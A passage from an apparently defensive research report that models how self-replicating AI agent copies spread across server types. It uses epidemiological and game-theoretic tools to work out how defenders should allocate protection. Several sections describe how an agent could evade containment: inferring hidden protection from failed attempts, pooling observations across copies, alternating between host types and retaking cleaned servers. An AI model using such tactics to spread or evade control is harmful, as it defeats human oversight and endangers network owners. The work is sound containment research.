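The invented outbreak's maximum of 440 hosts is not comparable to Crawley and Tanaka's threshold of 463, which is a number of agents active at the same time, whereas 440 is the total number of hosts that copies ever take. Their model also holds the mix of agents and the external conditions fixed as the population grows, and assumes that resources do not become scarce. It therefore cannot show whether a few poorly protected machines could support enough copies to make better-protected ones vulnerable.

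An extension would have to track the number of active copies on each host type, N_i. One possible form is

dN_i/dt = f_i Σ_j a_ij(N) N_j − μ_i N_i

Here f_i is the share of type-i hosts that copies can still take, and μ_i is the rate at which defenders remove copies from that type. The rate a_ij(N) at which a copy on type j adds copies on type i would rise with the number of collaborating copies. If defenders notice large populations sooner, μ_i should also rise with the population, an extension Crawley and Tanaka suggest.

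Rough arithmetic shows what matters, even without measurements of a_ij. Suppose copies on GPU servers spread without help, only a group of 463 copies can compromise a hardened server, and spill-over adds nothing.

| Conditions on GPU servers | Most copies active at once, with 200 servers | Servers needed to reach 463 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies cannot retake cleaned servers, no coordination | 44 | about 2,100 |
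| Copies can retake cleaned servers, no coordination | 117 | about 790 |
| Copies can retake cleaned servers, with coordination | nearly 200 | just over 463 |

The first row assumes a constant removal rate, which gives a peak of 1 − (1 + ln R)/R of the servers. If copies do not coordinate, fixing servers as well as cleaning them therefore makes the required niche more than two and a half times as large.

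A group below its threshold can stay there even when it is next to a thriving population. Knipl and Röst study habitats where some local populations grow from any size and others shrink if they fall below a threshold (a strong Allee effect). If movement between them is weak, a population with a threshold can stay small indefinitely, sustained by arrivals. In one of their examples, the threshold is 30% of capacity, and solving the equations shows that the population grows past it once about 2.3% of each population moves per unit of time.

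Xia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stability and bifurcation analysis of a two-patch model with Allee effect*, find a related condition for animals that tend to move away from crowded places. In their rescaled units, a habitat with a threshold always fills from any non-zero start if its loss rate is below

sδ/(s + δ)

where s is the growth rate in the other habitat and δ is the strength of movement. This quantity is smaller than both s and δ, so fast growth in the niche cannot make up for very weak movement out of it.

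Movement can also harm a population by draining the habitat that sustains it. *Expansion or extinction* (2010) shows that when movement between two identical habitats with thresholds is strong, their average density determines whether the population survives. If one habitat starts full and the other empty, the average is 50% of capacity, so the population persists in both if the threshold is 30% and dies out in both if it is 60%. *The Allee-type ideal free distribution* (2014) finds that when individuals choose where to go, there can be up to three stable ways of dividing a population between two habitats at intermediate densities. Where copies gather may therefore depend on where they started.

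Bark beetles show that a permissive niche can help a real population cross a threshold. They usually breed in dead trees, which have no defences. A healthy tree can kill the first beetles that bore into it, but enough beetles together exhaust its defences. *Dispersal variability and associated population-level consequences in tree-killing bark beetles*, a simulation study, sets the minimum needed to do this at 30 to 200 beetles per tree, depending on the tree's resistance, and the crowding limit at 5,000.

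In *Trees Wanted—Dead or Alive!* (2011), Kausrud, Grégoire and colleagues model how each beetle chooses between dead trees, living trees and leaving. The population has one stable level at which beetles live mostly on dead trees and a higher one at which they kill living trees. A storm that briefly doubles the supply of dead trees can push the population to the higher level, where it may stay after the dead trees have gone. A hard winter can push it back. At a site in Belgium where wind had felled 70 spruces, beetles colonised 44 living trees in the same season, and the model reproduced the order of events well.

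The comparison depends on hardened servers being like living trees, so that many copies working together can take over a server that the same copies working separately could not. No published experiment has tested this. A test would need to run agents on several host types, vary the number of collaborating copies independently of the number of easy hosts, and record how often attempts on the hardened type succeed at each population size.

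## Working out how much protection one host type needs

Defenders who cannot protect every computer may want to start with the type where copies do best, such as the GPU servers in the invented population. Epidemiologists have a standard way to calculate how many hosts of one type need protection. It assumes that the pattern of spread stays the same afterwards, so the answer can be far too low if an agent moves its attempts elsewhere. (In what follows, attempts on a protected host always fail.)

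### The type reproduction number

If a measure applies equally to all host types, blocking a share 1 − 1/R of new cases brings R down to 1. *A new method for estimating the effort required* (Roberts and Heesterbeek, 2003) introduced the type reproduction number, T, as the equivalent of R for measures aimed at one type. T is the expected number of new cases of that type that one case of the type causes, either directly or through a chain of cases in other types only. Protecting more than a share 1 − 1/T of the type ends the spread.

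For two types, *Structure of epidemic models* gives the formula

T₁ = k₁₁ + k₁₂k₂₁/(1 − k₂₂)

In the first two-type example, a copy on type 1 makes an average of 0.5 copies on its own type and 0.9 on type 2. Each copy on type 2 starts a chain there that averages two copies, and each copy in the chain makes 0.4 on type 1. This indirect route adds 0.9 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.72, so T is 1.22 and defenders need to protect 18% of type-1 hosts. The required share for type 2 is also 18%. Protecting half of the type-2 hosts, nearly three times the share the rule requires, still failed against copies that made up for half of their losses by making more copies on type 1.

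With more types, the formula is

T = eᵀK[I − (I − P)K]⁻¹e

where type 1 is the type to protect, e is a column with 1 in the first place and zeros below, and P has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying K by I − P removes the first row, which leaves only spread to the other types, and the inverse adds up chains of every length among them.

The rule works only if the other types cannot sustain the spread among themselves, which in the two-type formula means k₂₂ must be below 1. Otherwise a single case that crosses over can start a chain that never ends and keeps sending cases back, so no amount of protection for the first type is enough.

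This condition can be hard to check. For sleeping sickness around Bipindi, Funk and colleagues estimated the reproduction number for all non-human animals together at 1.0, with a 46% probability that it was above 1, in which case no measure aimed only at people could eliminate the disease. In their simulations, the infection usually returned to people soon after it was eliminated in them, unless flies very rarely moved between species.

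When researchers estimate a reproduction number from one species and ignore infections that pass through the other, they are really estimating T. *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* points out that an estimate for badgers that keeps rising with the length of observation would fit a disease that cattle can sustain alone, because a longer study catches more of the cases that return to badgers through cattle. One set of published estimates for badgers, from 1.03 to 1.35, did rise in this way. An analyst who traces copies from one GPU server to the next through other machines can check for the same rise.

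### Blocking particular routes

Dividing a network into segments blocks some routes between hosts without protecting any host completely. Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche (2013), in *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control*, cover such measures with the target reproduction number. Let K_S contain the entries of K that a measure reduces, with zeros elsewhere. The target reproduction number is the spectral radius of

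K_S(I − K + K_S)⁻¹

and reducing the chosen entries by more than 1 − 1/T_S ends the spread, provided that the remaining entries cannot sustain it. (This is the corrected definition from a 2015 erratum.) Choosing one whole row gives the type reproduction number, and choosing every entry gives R.

In the two-type example, the target reproduction number for the route from type 2 to type 1 is 0.4 × 0.9/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.44, so defenders would have to block 31% of that spread. They would have to block the same percentage on the opposite route, because the formula multiplies spread in the two directions. Shuai and colleagues likewise find that controlling cholera requires the same percentage reduction whether it is made in the bacteria reaching the water or in people's exposure to contaminated water.

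They also prove that when R is above 1, a narrower measure always needs a larger reduction than a broader one that includes it. A measure can be too narrow to work at all, as in the GPU server example below.

### A stronger agent

Suppose each copy of a new agent makes 3.2 times as many attempts in the invented population, with the same success rates. The agent's within-type reproduction numbers are 0.64 on hardened servers (A), 1.6 on ordinary servers (B) and 7.68 on GPU servers (C). Under blind spread, R is the sum of each type's share of hosts multiplied by its within-type reproduction number, or 0.448 + 0.448 + 0.154 = 1.05.

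All columns of K have the same proportions under blind spread, so T for GPU servers simplifies to

T = 0.154/(1 − 0.448 − 0.448) = 1.48

and protecting 32% of them is enough. The condition holds because hardened and ordinary servers together have a reproduction number of only 0.90 under blind spread.

*Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* multiplies 1 − 1/T by a group's share of the population to compare measures aimed at groups of different sizes. The table applies this calculation to a network of 10,000 hosts.

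| Type to protect | T | Share of that type | Number of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types alike | 1.05 | 4.7% | 473 |
| A: hardened servers | 1.12 | 11% | 775 |
| B: ordinary servers | 1.12 | 11% | 310 |
| C: GPU servers | 1.48 | 32% | 65 |

Protecting 65 GPU servers would have the same effect as protecting 473 machines chosen at random. However, this apparent advantage, like every figure in the table, comes from the blind matrix.

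An agent that can see which GPU servers are protected can target the other 135. Each copy there still makes 7.68 others while free servers remain, so R* is unchanged. If defenders protect all 200, the agent can switch to ordinary servers, where R is 1.6. The value of 0.90 that satisfied the condition was low only because blind copies spent 70% of their attempts on hardened servers.

With every GPU server protected, R can still pass 1 even if only some attempts move to ordinary servers. This happens once copies aim about 38% of their attempts at ordinary servers and the rest at hardened ones. Under blind spread, 28% of attempts go to ordinary servers. Retrying failed attempts would not be enough, because only 2% of blind attempts go to GPU servers. If copies moved all of those to ordinary servers, R would be 0.93.

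Blocking routes has the same problem. If defenders isolate the GPU servers from one another and copies lose the blocked attempts, blind R falls only from 1.05 to 1.03, which is too little to contain even blind spread. An agent that chooses its hosts can alternate between GPU and ordinary servers, which gives an R of √(7.68 × 1.6), or about 3.5.

R* overstates the benefit of moving when very few unprotected hosts remain. The original, weaker agent could not sustain spread on ordinary servers, so leaving 20 GPU servers unprotected would limit its outbreak to about 44 hosts by the earlier formula, even though R* would still be 2.4. The stronger agent has no such limit, because it can keep spreading on 2,800 ordinary servers.

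### Visible and hidden protection

Visible protection divides a host type in two, because an agent can tell the protected hosts from the others. The success rate is zero on the protected hosts and unchanged on the rest. Hidden protection leaves a single type with a lower success rate. If defenders secretly protect a share f of the GPU servers, that share of attempts on them fails, and

R = max(7.68(1 − f), 1.6)

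The agent does better on ordinary servers once f exceeds 79%. The table compares this agent with blind spread and with an agent that recognises protected hosts without using any resources.

| Hosts protected | R, blind spread | R*, hidden protection | R*, visible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 7.68 | 7.68 |
| 32% of C | 1.00 | 5.22 | 7.68 |
| 79% of C | 0.93 | 1.61 | 7.68 |
| All of C | 0.90 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
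| 87% of C and 38% of B | 0.75 | just below 1 | 7.68 |
| All of B and C | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Hidden protection therefore has to cover about 1,240 hosts, and visible protection has to cover all 3,000 ordinary and GPU servers, both far more than 65. Each host type with a within-type reproduction number R_i above 1 now needs at least a fraction 1 − 1/R_i of its hosts protected, because the agent can concentrate on whichever type defenders neglect.

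The effort of inspecting hosts reduces the gap only slightly. If inspecting a host takes 1% of the effort of an attempt, visibly protecting every GPU server and 94% of ordinary servers brings R down to 1. That leaves 167 ordinary servers unprotected.

Car theft provides evidence of the difference. Lojack is a small radio transmitter, hidden in a car, that helps the police find the car after a theft. In the United States, thieves could not tell which cars had one. Ayres and Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), associate Lojack's arrival with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities, and estimate that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, theft rates fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after Lojack was introduced, though other causes may have contributed.

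In Mexico, Ford fitted the device to certain models in four states and advertised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimates that thefts of those cars fell by 48%, while thefts of the same models in other states rose by 52%. The percentages exaggerate how much theft moved, because far fewer of these cars were stolen in the other states to begin with. Thefts fell by about 119 a year in the protected group and rose by 22 elsewhere, so about 18% of the prevented thefts moved to other states. He found no clear shift to other models, probably because many thieves wanted parts for a particular one.

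Thieves risk arrest when they steal a car with a tracker, which probably explains why a few hidden devices can have a large effect. An agent that loses only one attempt on a protected server has less reason to avoid the whole type. The formula for hidden protection includes no deterrence, and the effect would be larger if a failed attempt also led defenders to the copy. (Decoy hosts make use of this.)

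Mosquito repellents also turn attackers away without removing them. In *Do Topical Repellents Divert Mosquitoes within a Community?*, Maia, Onyango and colleagues (2013) rotated repellent and placebo lotions among 49 households in three Tanzanian villages. When 80% of households had repellent, the households without it had about four times as many mosquitoes as when nobody had it.

That is more than diversion within a village can easily explain. Homes with repellent had only 8% fewer mosquitoes in those weeks, and if all of the missing mosquitoes had moved to the remaining fifth of homes, numbers there would have risen by about a third. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. *A crossover study to evaluate the diversion of malaria vectors*, a later trial with mosquito coils in the same area, found only slight diversion.

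Insecticide-treated bed nets both repel and kill mosquitoes. *Exploring the contributions of bed nets, cattle, insecticides and excitorepellency* (Killeen and Smith, 2007) finds that killing mosquitoes also protects people without nets, while repelling them can increase bites on those people if there are no cattle to bite instead. In *An Epidemiological Model of the Effects of Insecticide-Treated Bed Nets*, killing mosquitoes benefits the wider community most when nets repel few of them and most people use nets. Similarly, visible protection on a server may drive a copy away before defenders can detect and remove it.

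Secrecy matters less when a measure covers every host of a type. If faster detection cuts attempts per copy by 32% on all GPU servers, R* falls to 5.22 whether or not the agent knows about it, because the agent has no better GPU servers to choose. The type reproduction number is the same whether defenders make hosts harder to occupy or make copies on them less productive, so the requirement under blind spread is again 32%.

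### How long secrecy lasts

An agent that cannot see the protection can still infer it from failed attempts. Suppose defenders secretly protect 90% of the GPU servers. An agent that keeps aiming at them has an R of 0.77 and dies out, but one that switches to ordinary servers has an R of 1.6. The agent needs few attempts to notice the change. If 40% of attempts still succeeded, ten failures in a row would happen 0.6% of the time, but under 90% protection they happen about two-thirds of the time.

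Learning which GPU servers are protected is harder. If defenders chose the protected servers at random, a failure on one gives no information about the next, but defenders often protect machines department by department. If hidden protection covers 90% of the GPU servers in one half of the network and 50% in the other, an agent that cannot distinguish the halves has an R of 2.3, while one that prefers the weaker half has an R of 3.84. Twenty attempts in each half would produce about one success in the first and four in the second. A copy makes about 19 attempts on average, so two copies that pooled their results could often detect the pattern.

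Copies learn even more from successful attempts than from failed ones. If defenders remove a copy without fixing the server, other copies can return to it because they have learned that it was unprotected. As long as such servers remain available, R on them is 7.68, regardless of how many other servers have hidden protection.

Copies don't need a long memory to pass on such lessons. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies thousands of AI agents that discovered in June 2026 that they could edit a small public wiki. The agents each lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, but they used the wiki to help one another pass a timed test, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. They were not copying themselves, so the study shows only that short-lived agents can share information in this way.

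*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) examines how long a defender can benefit from secrecy. Secrecy and deception help for only one period if the attacker learns the previous period's defences at the start of each new one, but deception can last longer if past defences stay unknown. An attacker who learns only from the results of attacks can be slow to work out how strong the defender is. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker who is 90% sure that a defender is weak becomes 88% sure after a failed attack and 93% sure after a successful one.

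They also note that much other work recommends disclosing defences. But in their model the attacker faces one defender and must either attack or do nothing, so a visible defence can prevent the attack altogether. An agent with thousands of other hosts available is more likely to choose another than to stop.

Protection can also weaken even if no details of it have leaked. In the 33-host experiment, agents exploited three weaknesses first made public after the model's training ended. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* also notes that patching one weakness may block only one way into a host. Defenders should therefore calculate f from the share of hosts on which attempts fail, rather than the share with a particular patch, and measure it again as new weaknesses become known.

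### A procedure that allows for redirection

The type reproduction number is still a useful starting point, because a protective measure that fails against a fixed pattern of spread will usually also fail against an agent that can choose its hosts.

1. Build K from the current pattern of attempts and compute T for the type to protect. If the other types can sustain the spread, add more types to the measure.
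2. Use 1 − 1/T as the initial coverage.
3. Change the success rates, attempts per copy and available routes to reflect the measure. If an agent could recognise protected hosts, make them a separate type.
4. Recompute R* over all the policies that remain available.
5. If R* is still above 1, list the types whose within-type reproduction numbers are above 1, along with any routes between types that sustain spread together. Extend the measure to cover them and return to step 3.

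For the stronger agent, the first round calls for protecting 32% of GPU servers. With hidden protection, R* is then 5.22, and the list contains both GPU and ordinary servers. Raising coverage to 87% of GPU servers leaves ordinary servers on the list at 1.6, and covering 38% of those brings R* just below 1. Defenders should leave a margin, because any loss of secrecy would raise R* again. If the budget is too small to provide enough coverage for every type on the list, they have to decide how to divide it.

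### How to recognise redirection

Under blind spread, protecting the GPU servers raises ordinary servers' share of new copies from 56% to 67%, only because new copies no longer land on GPU servers. A larger share on ordinary servers therefore does not prove that agents have redirected their attempts.

Better evidence comes from the rows of K that the measure should not have changed. Under blind spread, a copy of the stronger agent on an ordinary server makes an average of 0.45 new copies on other ordinary servers, and protecting GPU servers does not change this figure. If it rises towards 1.6 while the success rate per attempt stays the same, copies are either directing a larger share of their attempts at ordinary servers or making more attempts in total. Investigators can tell which from records of all attempts, including failures.

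If protection is hidden from agents, defenders should watch the success rate of attempts on GPU servers. With 87% coverage, about 5% of attempts should succeed. A rise towards 40% would suggest that agents have learned to recognise the unprotected servers, or that the protection has stopped working. Testing a sample of protected servers would show whether the protection still works.

Comparing protected hosts with unprotected ones after the measure begins would exaggerate its benefit, because redirected attempts raise the numbers for the unprotected hosts. In the Mexican data, a fall of 48% in one group and a rise of 52% in the other would look like a 66% reduction if the second group were the baseline. Gonzalez-Navarro avoided this by comparing each group with its own past. He also found that thefts of the protected models rose by 156% in the nearest states without Lojack, with no statistically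 significant rise farther away. Among hosts, finding the largest increases on those that copies can reach most easily from the protected group would similarly be strong evidence of redirection.

In a test network, researchers can switch protection on and off in rotation, as Maia and colleagues did with repellent.

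## Dividing a containment budget against an agent that responds to it

Defenders who cannot afford enough protection for every host type have to decide where to spend first, and an agent that notices their decision can respond to it. Suppose that defenders commit to a plan and the agent then plays its best response, meaning the choice policy that spreads fastest given the defences in place. The defenders' problem is to find

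min over plans [ max over choice policies R ]

The part in brackets is R* under a given plan. Game theorists call the plan with the lowest R* the minimax plan.

### Lowering the highest number first

In the simple case where one type is the best target for every copy, R* is the largest of the within-type reproduction numbers R_i, so spending on any other type doesn't change it. The minimax plan is therefore to lower the highest R_i until it equals the second highest, then lower both together until they equal the third, and so on until the budget runs out.

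Suppose that in the invented population each unit of money spent on a type divides its R_i by e, or about 2.72, and that defenders have one unit. If they spend a on hardened servers, b on ordinary servers and c on GPU servers, R under blind spread is

0.14e^(−a) + 0.14e^(−b) + 0.048e^(−c)

where the numbers in front are each type's share of hosts multiplied by its R_i.

| Plan | Spent on A | Spent on B | Spent on C | R, blind spread | R* |
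|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.40 |
| Best against blind spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 | 2.40 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.72 |
| Minimax | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

The best plan against blind spread spends nothing on the GPU servers until the budget passes 2.14 units, because only one blind attempt in fifty reaches them. By then, blind R would be 0.14, but an agent that chose its hosts would still have an R of 2.4. The minimax plan is only slightly worse against blind spread, which dies out quickly whether R is 0.22 or 0.30.

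Bringing the GPU servers down to the level of the ordinary servers takes ln(2.4/0.5), or 1.57 units, so a budget of one unit never gets that far. With two units, defenders would put 1.78 on GPU servers and 0.22 on ordinary servers, and R* would be 0.40. In general, the lowest level r that a budget can reach satisfies

Σ max(0, ln(R_i/r)) = budget

Setting r to 1 gives the budget needed for containment. It is 0.88 units for the original agent and 2.51 for the stronger agent of the previous section, whose R_i is above 1 on both GPU and ordinary servers. The budget needed depends heavily on how many types are dangerous. If ten separate types each had an R_i of 2.4, defenders would need 8.8 units.

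### Cost per type and cost per host

So far, spending a given amount on a host type has bought the same improvement whether that type makes up 2% or 70% of hosts. This is realistic for work that defenders do once per type, such as preparing and testing a safer configuration. Other measures, such as replacing old machines, cost about the same per host.

If cost is proportional to the number of hosts, the plan that is best against blind spread is also the minimax plan. Type i contributes q_i R_i to blind R, where q_i is its share of hosts, and dividing R_i by e costs an amount proportional to q_i. The q_i cancels, so a unit of money lowers blind R most when it is spent on the type with the highest current R_i, which is also the type targeted under the levelling rule.

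Suppose one unit is now the cost of dividing R_i by e on every host in the network. A budget of 0.02 is just enough to treat all the GPU servers, which lowers blind R by 0.030 and R* from 2.4 to 0.88. Spending the same budget on ordinary servers would lower blind R by 0.010, and spending it on hardened ones would lower it by 0.004. A defender with these costs would therefore choose the right plan even without considering whether the agent chooses its hosts.

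The two aims can again lead to different plans if some hosts cost more to treat than others. Neglected machines may well cost more, because nobody maintains them and defenders first have to find them. A planner who assumes blind spread compares R_i divided by the cost per host, and so would start with ordinary servers if a GPU server cost more than 4.8 times as much to treat (2.4/0.5). In the earlier example, where the total cost of treating each type was the same, a GPU server cost 14 times as much to treat as an ordinary one.

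### Spreading hosts evenly

Defenders can also even out a network by changing where its vulnerable hosts are. Chen and Ji treat this as a game between a worm, which divides its attempts among networks, and defenders, who distribute a vulnerable application among the same networks while the total number of vulnerable machines stays fixed.

The worm's best response is to aim every attempt at the network with the highest density of vulnerable machines, so defenders want to make that density as low as possible. Because the average density is fixed, the highest density is lowest when all networks have the same density, so the best deployment is an even one. The worm's best targeting is then no faster than random targeting. In simulations with the Witty worm's parameters, a worm that targeted networks by density took at least six times as long to spread when vulnerable machines were evenly distributed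 as when they had the real distribution of Witty's victims.

Chen and Ji acknowledge that nobody controls how an application is deployed across the whole Internet, but suggest that the administrator of a company network could follow the rule. The benefit would be narrower against an AI agent. Spreading GPU servers evenly across the network removes the information that a host's location provides, but an agent that inspects machines directly can still recognise a GPU server wherever it is. The even spread can still keep the search long, because it leaves no clusters of GPU servers for copies to find.

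### Defending routes between types

The levelling rule for types fails when the best target depends on the host a copy already occupies. In the earlier example with low-compute hosts (L) and GPU hosts (G), copies can sustain the spread by alternating between the types, so a defender who looked only at the reproduction number within each type would miss the danger.

If each copy aims at one type, R* is the largest geometric mean along any closed route, one that returns to its starting type. The example has three such routes: L to L (0.9), G to G (0.9), and the round trip between L and G (√(0.8 × 1.8) = 1.2). Defenders should level these routes rather than the types. Reducing either half of the round trip by 31% brings its mean to 1. No amount of spending on the other two routes lowers R* below 1.2.

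When defenders also have several options for each type, the problem becomes a game in which one side tries to slow a population's growth and the other tries to speed it up. *Entropy Games and Matrix Multiplication Games* (Asarin, Cervelle and colleagues, 2018) introduced games of this kind. Two players, Despot and Tribune, take turns choosing actions, and each action allows one or more next positions. A third participant, People, may move to any of them. The payoff is the growth rate of the number of possible histories, which Despot tries to minimise and Tribune to maximise. In one version, the positions are species and each action replaces an organism with a set of others, so the payoff is the growth rate of a population. The paper mentions the spread of computer viruses as a possible application. For containment, Despot is the defender, Tribune is the agent, and weights on the moves represent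 the average numbers of new copies.

Every entropy game provably has a value, which is a growth rate that Despot can keep the population from exceeding and that Tribune can guarantee. Each side also has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position. A defender with a separate list of measures for each host type therefore gains nothing by changing measures from one generation to the next.

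Akian and colleagues compute the value with an operator that looks one generation ahead. Suppose that defenders of the L and G hosts can halve one route out of each type. Let x_L and x_G be the expected numbers of copies that descend from one copy on L or G after a given number of generations, when both sides play as well as they can. For one more generation, the numbers become

new x_L = min{ max(0.45x_L, 0.8x_G), max(0.9x_L, 0.4x_G) }

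new x_G = min{ max(0.9x_L, 0.9x_G), max(1.8x_L, 0.45x_G) }

The agent chooses its target in each inner maximum, and the defenders choose which route to halve in each outer minimum. Starting from 1 and 1, the numbers become 0.8 and 0.9, then 0.72 and 0.81, and both are multiplied by 0.9 in every later generation. The value is therefore 0.9, which is below 1, so defenders can contain the spread. To do so, they must halve at least one of the crossings between types. If they halve only the two within-type routes, the agent alternates between types and R* is still 1.2.

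For larger games, Akian and colleagues also adapt policy improvement to two players. The method finds the agent's best response to the defender's current measures, improves those measures, and repeats. They prove that an exact solution takes polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) if the number of positions where the defender has a real choice is fixed. Their approach gives no such guarantee if only the agent's choices are limited. A defender considering measures for a few host types therefore has a tractable problem even if the agent has many options. *Solving irreducible stochastic mean-payoff games and entropy games by relative Krasnoselskii-Mann iteration* (Akian and Naepels, 2023) described it as an open question whether a polynomial-time method exists for the general case. The paper gives a faster-converging method for games in which every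 type can eventually lead to every other.

### When the order of moves matters

In an entropy game, neither side benefits from seeing the other's strategy first. The reason is a theorem about spectral radii, which Kozyakin (2016), in *Minimax theorem for the spectral radius of the product of non-negative matrices*, extends to a wider class of problems. If one side picks a matrix A from one set and the other picks B from another, then

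min over A max over B ρ(AB) = max over B min over A ρ(AB)

where ρ is the spectral radius. On the left, the minimiser commits first and the maximiser responds. On the right, the order is reversed.

The theorem needs a condition on both sets, most usefully that the rows are independent, as in a product family. For a defender, this means that the measure chosen for one host type does not restrict the measures available for another. The player can then adopt a better option for one row without making any other row worse. Kozyakin shows that the theorem also holds for some other sets, including those whose matrices can be ordered so that every entry rises from one matrix to the next. A single security setting for the whole network would give such a set.

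A shared budget can violate the condition, because money spent on one type can't be spent on another. Kozyakin's counterexample has the same structure. Each player picks one of two positions, and the spectral radius is 1 if they pick the same one and 0 otherwise. The player who chooses second therefore decides the result. The maximiser would match the minimiser's position and get 1, while the minimiser would pick the other position and get 0.

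Whether defenders or the agent must commit first can determine whether spread takes off. In the version of the invented population where defenders have isolated the GPU servers from one another, the agent alternates between GPU and ordinary servers, and R is √1.2, or 1.10. Suppose the GPU servers form two equal groups, and defenders have the budget to close only one. If defenders go first, copies aim at the open group and R remains 1.10. If the agent has to fix its policy first, its best policy is to divide its attempts evenly between the groups. Closing either group then wastes half of those attempts, and R falls to √0.6, or 0.77. With a separate budget for each group, defenders would close both, and the order would make no difference.

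A divisible budget also removes the problem in this example, where order matters because the measure is all or nothing. If each unit spent on a group divides that group's success rate by e, the best plan spends half the budget on each group, and R is the same whichever side goes first.

Defenders can respond to a worm with fixed targeting weights, but an agent that can adjust its targeting responds to them, so the cautious estimate of R is the one in which defenders move first. Defenders could still get the lower R by hiding their latest move from the agent. If they closed one of the two groups at random in each generation and copies could not tell which, half of the attempts would fail on average and R would again be 0.77, even if the agent knew the procedure. *Reachability for Branching Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Etessami, Martinov and colleagues, 2018) studies branching populations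 in which both sides choose at the same time. The player trying to prevent the population from ever reaching a certain type always has an optimal strategy that uses fixed probabilities for each type, but in general that player has to randomise.

### Finding a plan for a large network

Real networks may have hundreds of host types with different costs, too many to level by hand. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Network Protection Against Spreading Processes* (Preciado, Zargham and colleagues, 2013) solves a version of the problem in which the pattern of spread is fixed. Defenders can pay to lower the rate at which each node becomes infected, raise the rate at which it recovers, or both. The paper finds the plan that makes an infection die out fastest for a given budget, and the cheapest plan that makes it die out at a given rate. It illustrates the method with an epidemic in an air transport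 network.

The method, geometric programming, takes logarithms of the unknown rates, which makes the problem convex. This means that a plan no small change can improve is the best plan overall, so a computer can find it in polynomial time. The method works for a wide class of cost functions. *Traffic Control for Network Protection Against Spreading Processes* (2013) adds limits on the traffic along each link, which correspond to segmenting a computer network. In its simulated pandemic, simple rules of thumb could not in general reproduce the best pattern of restrictions.

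Both papers assume that whatever is spreading doesn't respond to the defences, but the same method can allow for choice. For a fixed matrix, R is no higher than r if there are positive values w_i that satisfy

Σ_i w_i k_ij ≤ r w_j

for every host type j. If copies can choose, the inequality must hold for every option available on each type. The invented population has three types with three possible targets each, so it needs nine inequalities, although there are 27 policies that give each type a single target. The additional inequalities have the same form, and the problem remains convex. Asarin and colleagues use inequalities of this kind to test in polynomial time whether any policy can exceed a given growth rate.

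All-or-nothing measures are harder to optimise. *Maximal acyclic subgraphs and closest stable matrices* (Cvetković and Protasov, 2019) examines how to cut links in a network until no route leads back to its starting point, which brings the spectral radius to zero. If each node has its own limit on the number of incoming links that defenders can cut, the paper's algorithm finds the smallest sufficient limit within seconds for 100 nodes and in about ten minutes for 1,000. Minimising the total number of cuts is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Defenders with a shared budget for blocking routes may have to accept an approximate plan, but they can still calculate its R* exactly, and containment requires only that R* be below 1.

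### When owners decide separately

Many networks have no single defender, and each owner pays to protect its own machines. When attacks are random, economists usually conclude that owners spend too little, because protecting one machine also protects those it might have infected and the owner ignores that benefit.

Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, show that a strategic attacker can reverse this. In their model, each owner pays for a probability of being immune, an attacker who has seen these investments picks a starting point, and the infection spreads along the network's links. Investing therefore also pushes the attack towards somebody else, so owners may try to outspend one another. In an example with two linked owners, each buys a 66% chance of immunity, although 63% would be best for the pair.

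Which effect is stronger depends on the cost of targeting. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that this cost rises with the attacker's precision. In networks where every position is equivalent, owners always invest too little if the cost of precise targeting is high enough, because the attack is then almost random, and they can invest too much only if the cost is low. De Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019) likewise find under-investment against random attacks in a model of leaked information, but note that this result may not hold against strategic attackers.

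The attacker in Acemoglu and colleagues' model chooses only once, whereas every copy of an AI agent can choose again. If their result carries over to such agents, making hosts easier to inspect would shift owners from spending too little on protection towards spending too much. Total spending might rise while R* stayed above 1, because owners of well-protected machines would compete with one another while other machines remained neglected.

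Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, reaches a related conclusion about terrorism. In the model, a defender protects several sites without knowing how much the attacker values each one. The attacker observes the defences and attacks the site where that value multiplied by the chance of success is highest. Because protecting one site makes attacks on the others more likely, a central defender does better than separate ones. The best allocation often leaves the least valuable sites undefended. Bier contrasts this with American rules that guaranteed every state 0.75% of certain preparedness grants, regardless of risk. A similar rule in the invented population, giving each host type a third of the money, would leave R* at 1.72, although the same budget could bring it to 0.88.

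A defender may also sometimes prefer to leave a site more vulnerable even if improving it would cost nothing, because the improvement would push attacks towards a more valuable site, according to the later formal paper by Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), also called *Choosing What to Protect*. A defender whose only aim is to lower R* does not have this problem. Extra protection cannot raise R*, because it removes or weakens some of the agent's options and never creates a better one. The problem returns if some hosts matter for other reasons, such as the computers that run a hospital.

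Bier also finds that a defender prefers its defences to be public, so that they steer the attacker. A levelled plan that doesn't rely on hidden protection is no less effective if the agent discovers it, because R* already assumes that the agent knows the defences.

Bier recommends spreading money more widely when the defender is uncertain about the attacker, and the same reasoning applies to an uncertain R_i. Suppose the R_i of ordinary servers could be anything from 0.5 to 1.2. With one unit of money, levelling against the higher figure puts 0.85 on GPU servers and 0.15 on ordinary servers, and R* is 1.03 whichever figure is right. Putting everything on GPU servers gives an R* of 0.88 if the lower figure is right and 1.2 if the higher one is. The hedged plan therefore narrowly fails in both cases, while the concentrated plan works if the lower figure is right. Defenders could avoid this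 choice by raising the budget to 1.06 units, or by spending some of it on measuring ordinary servers more accurately.

### If agents choose badly

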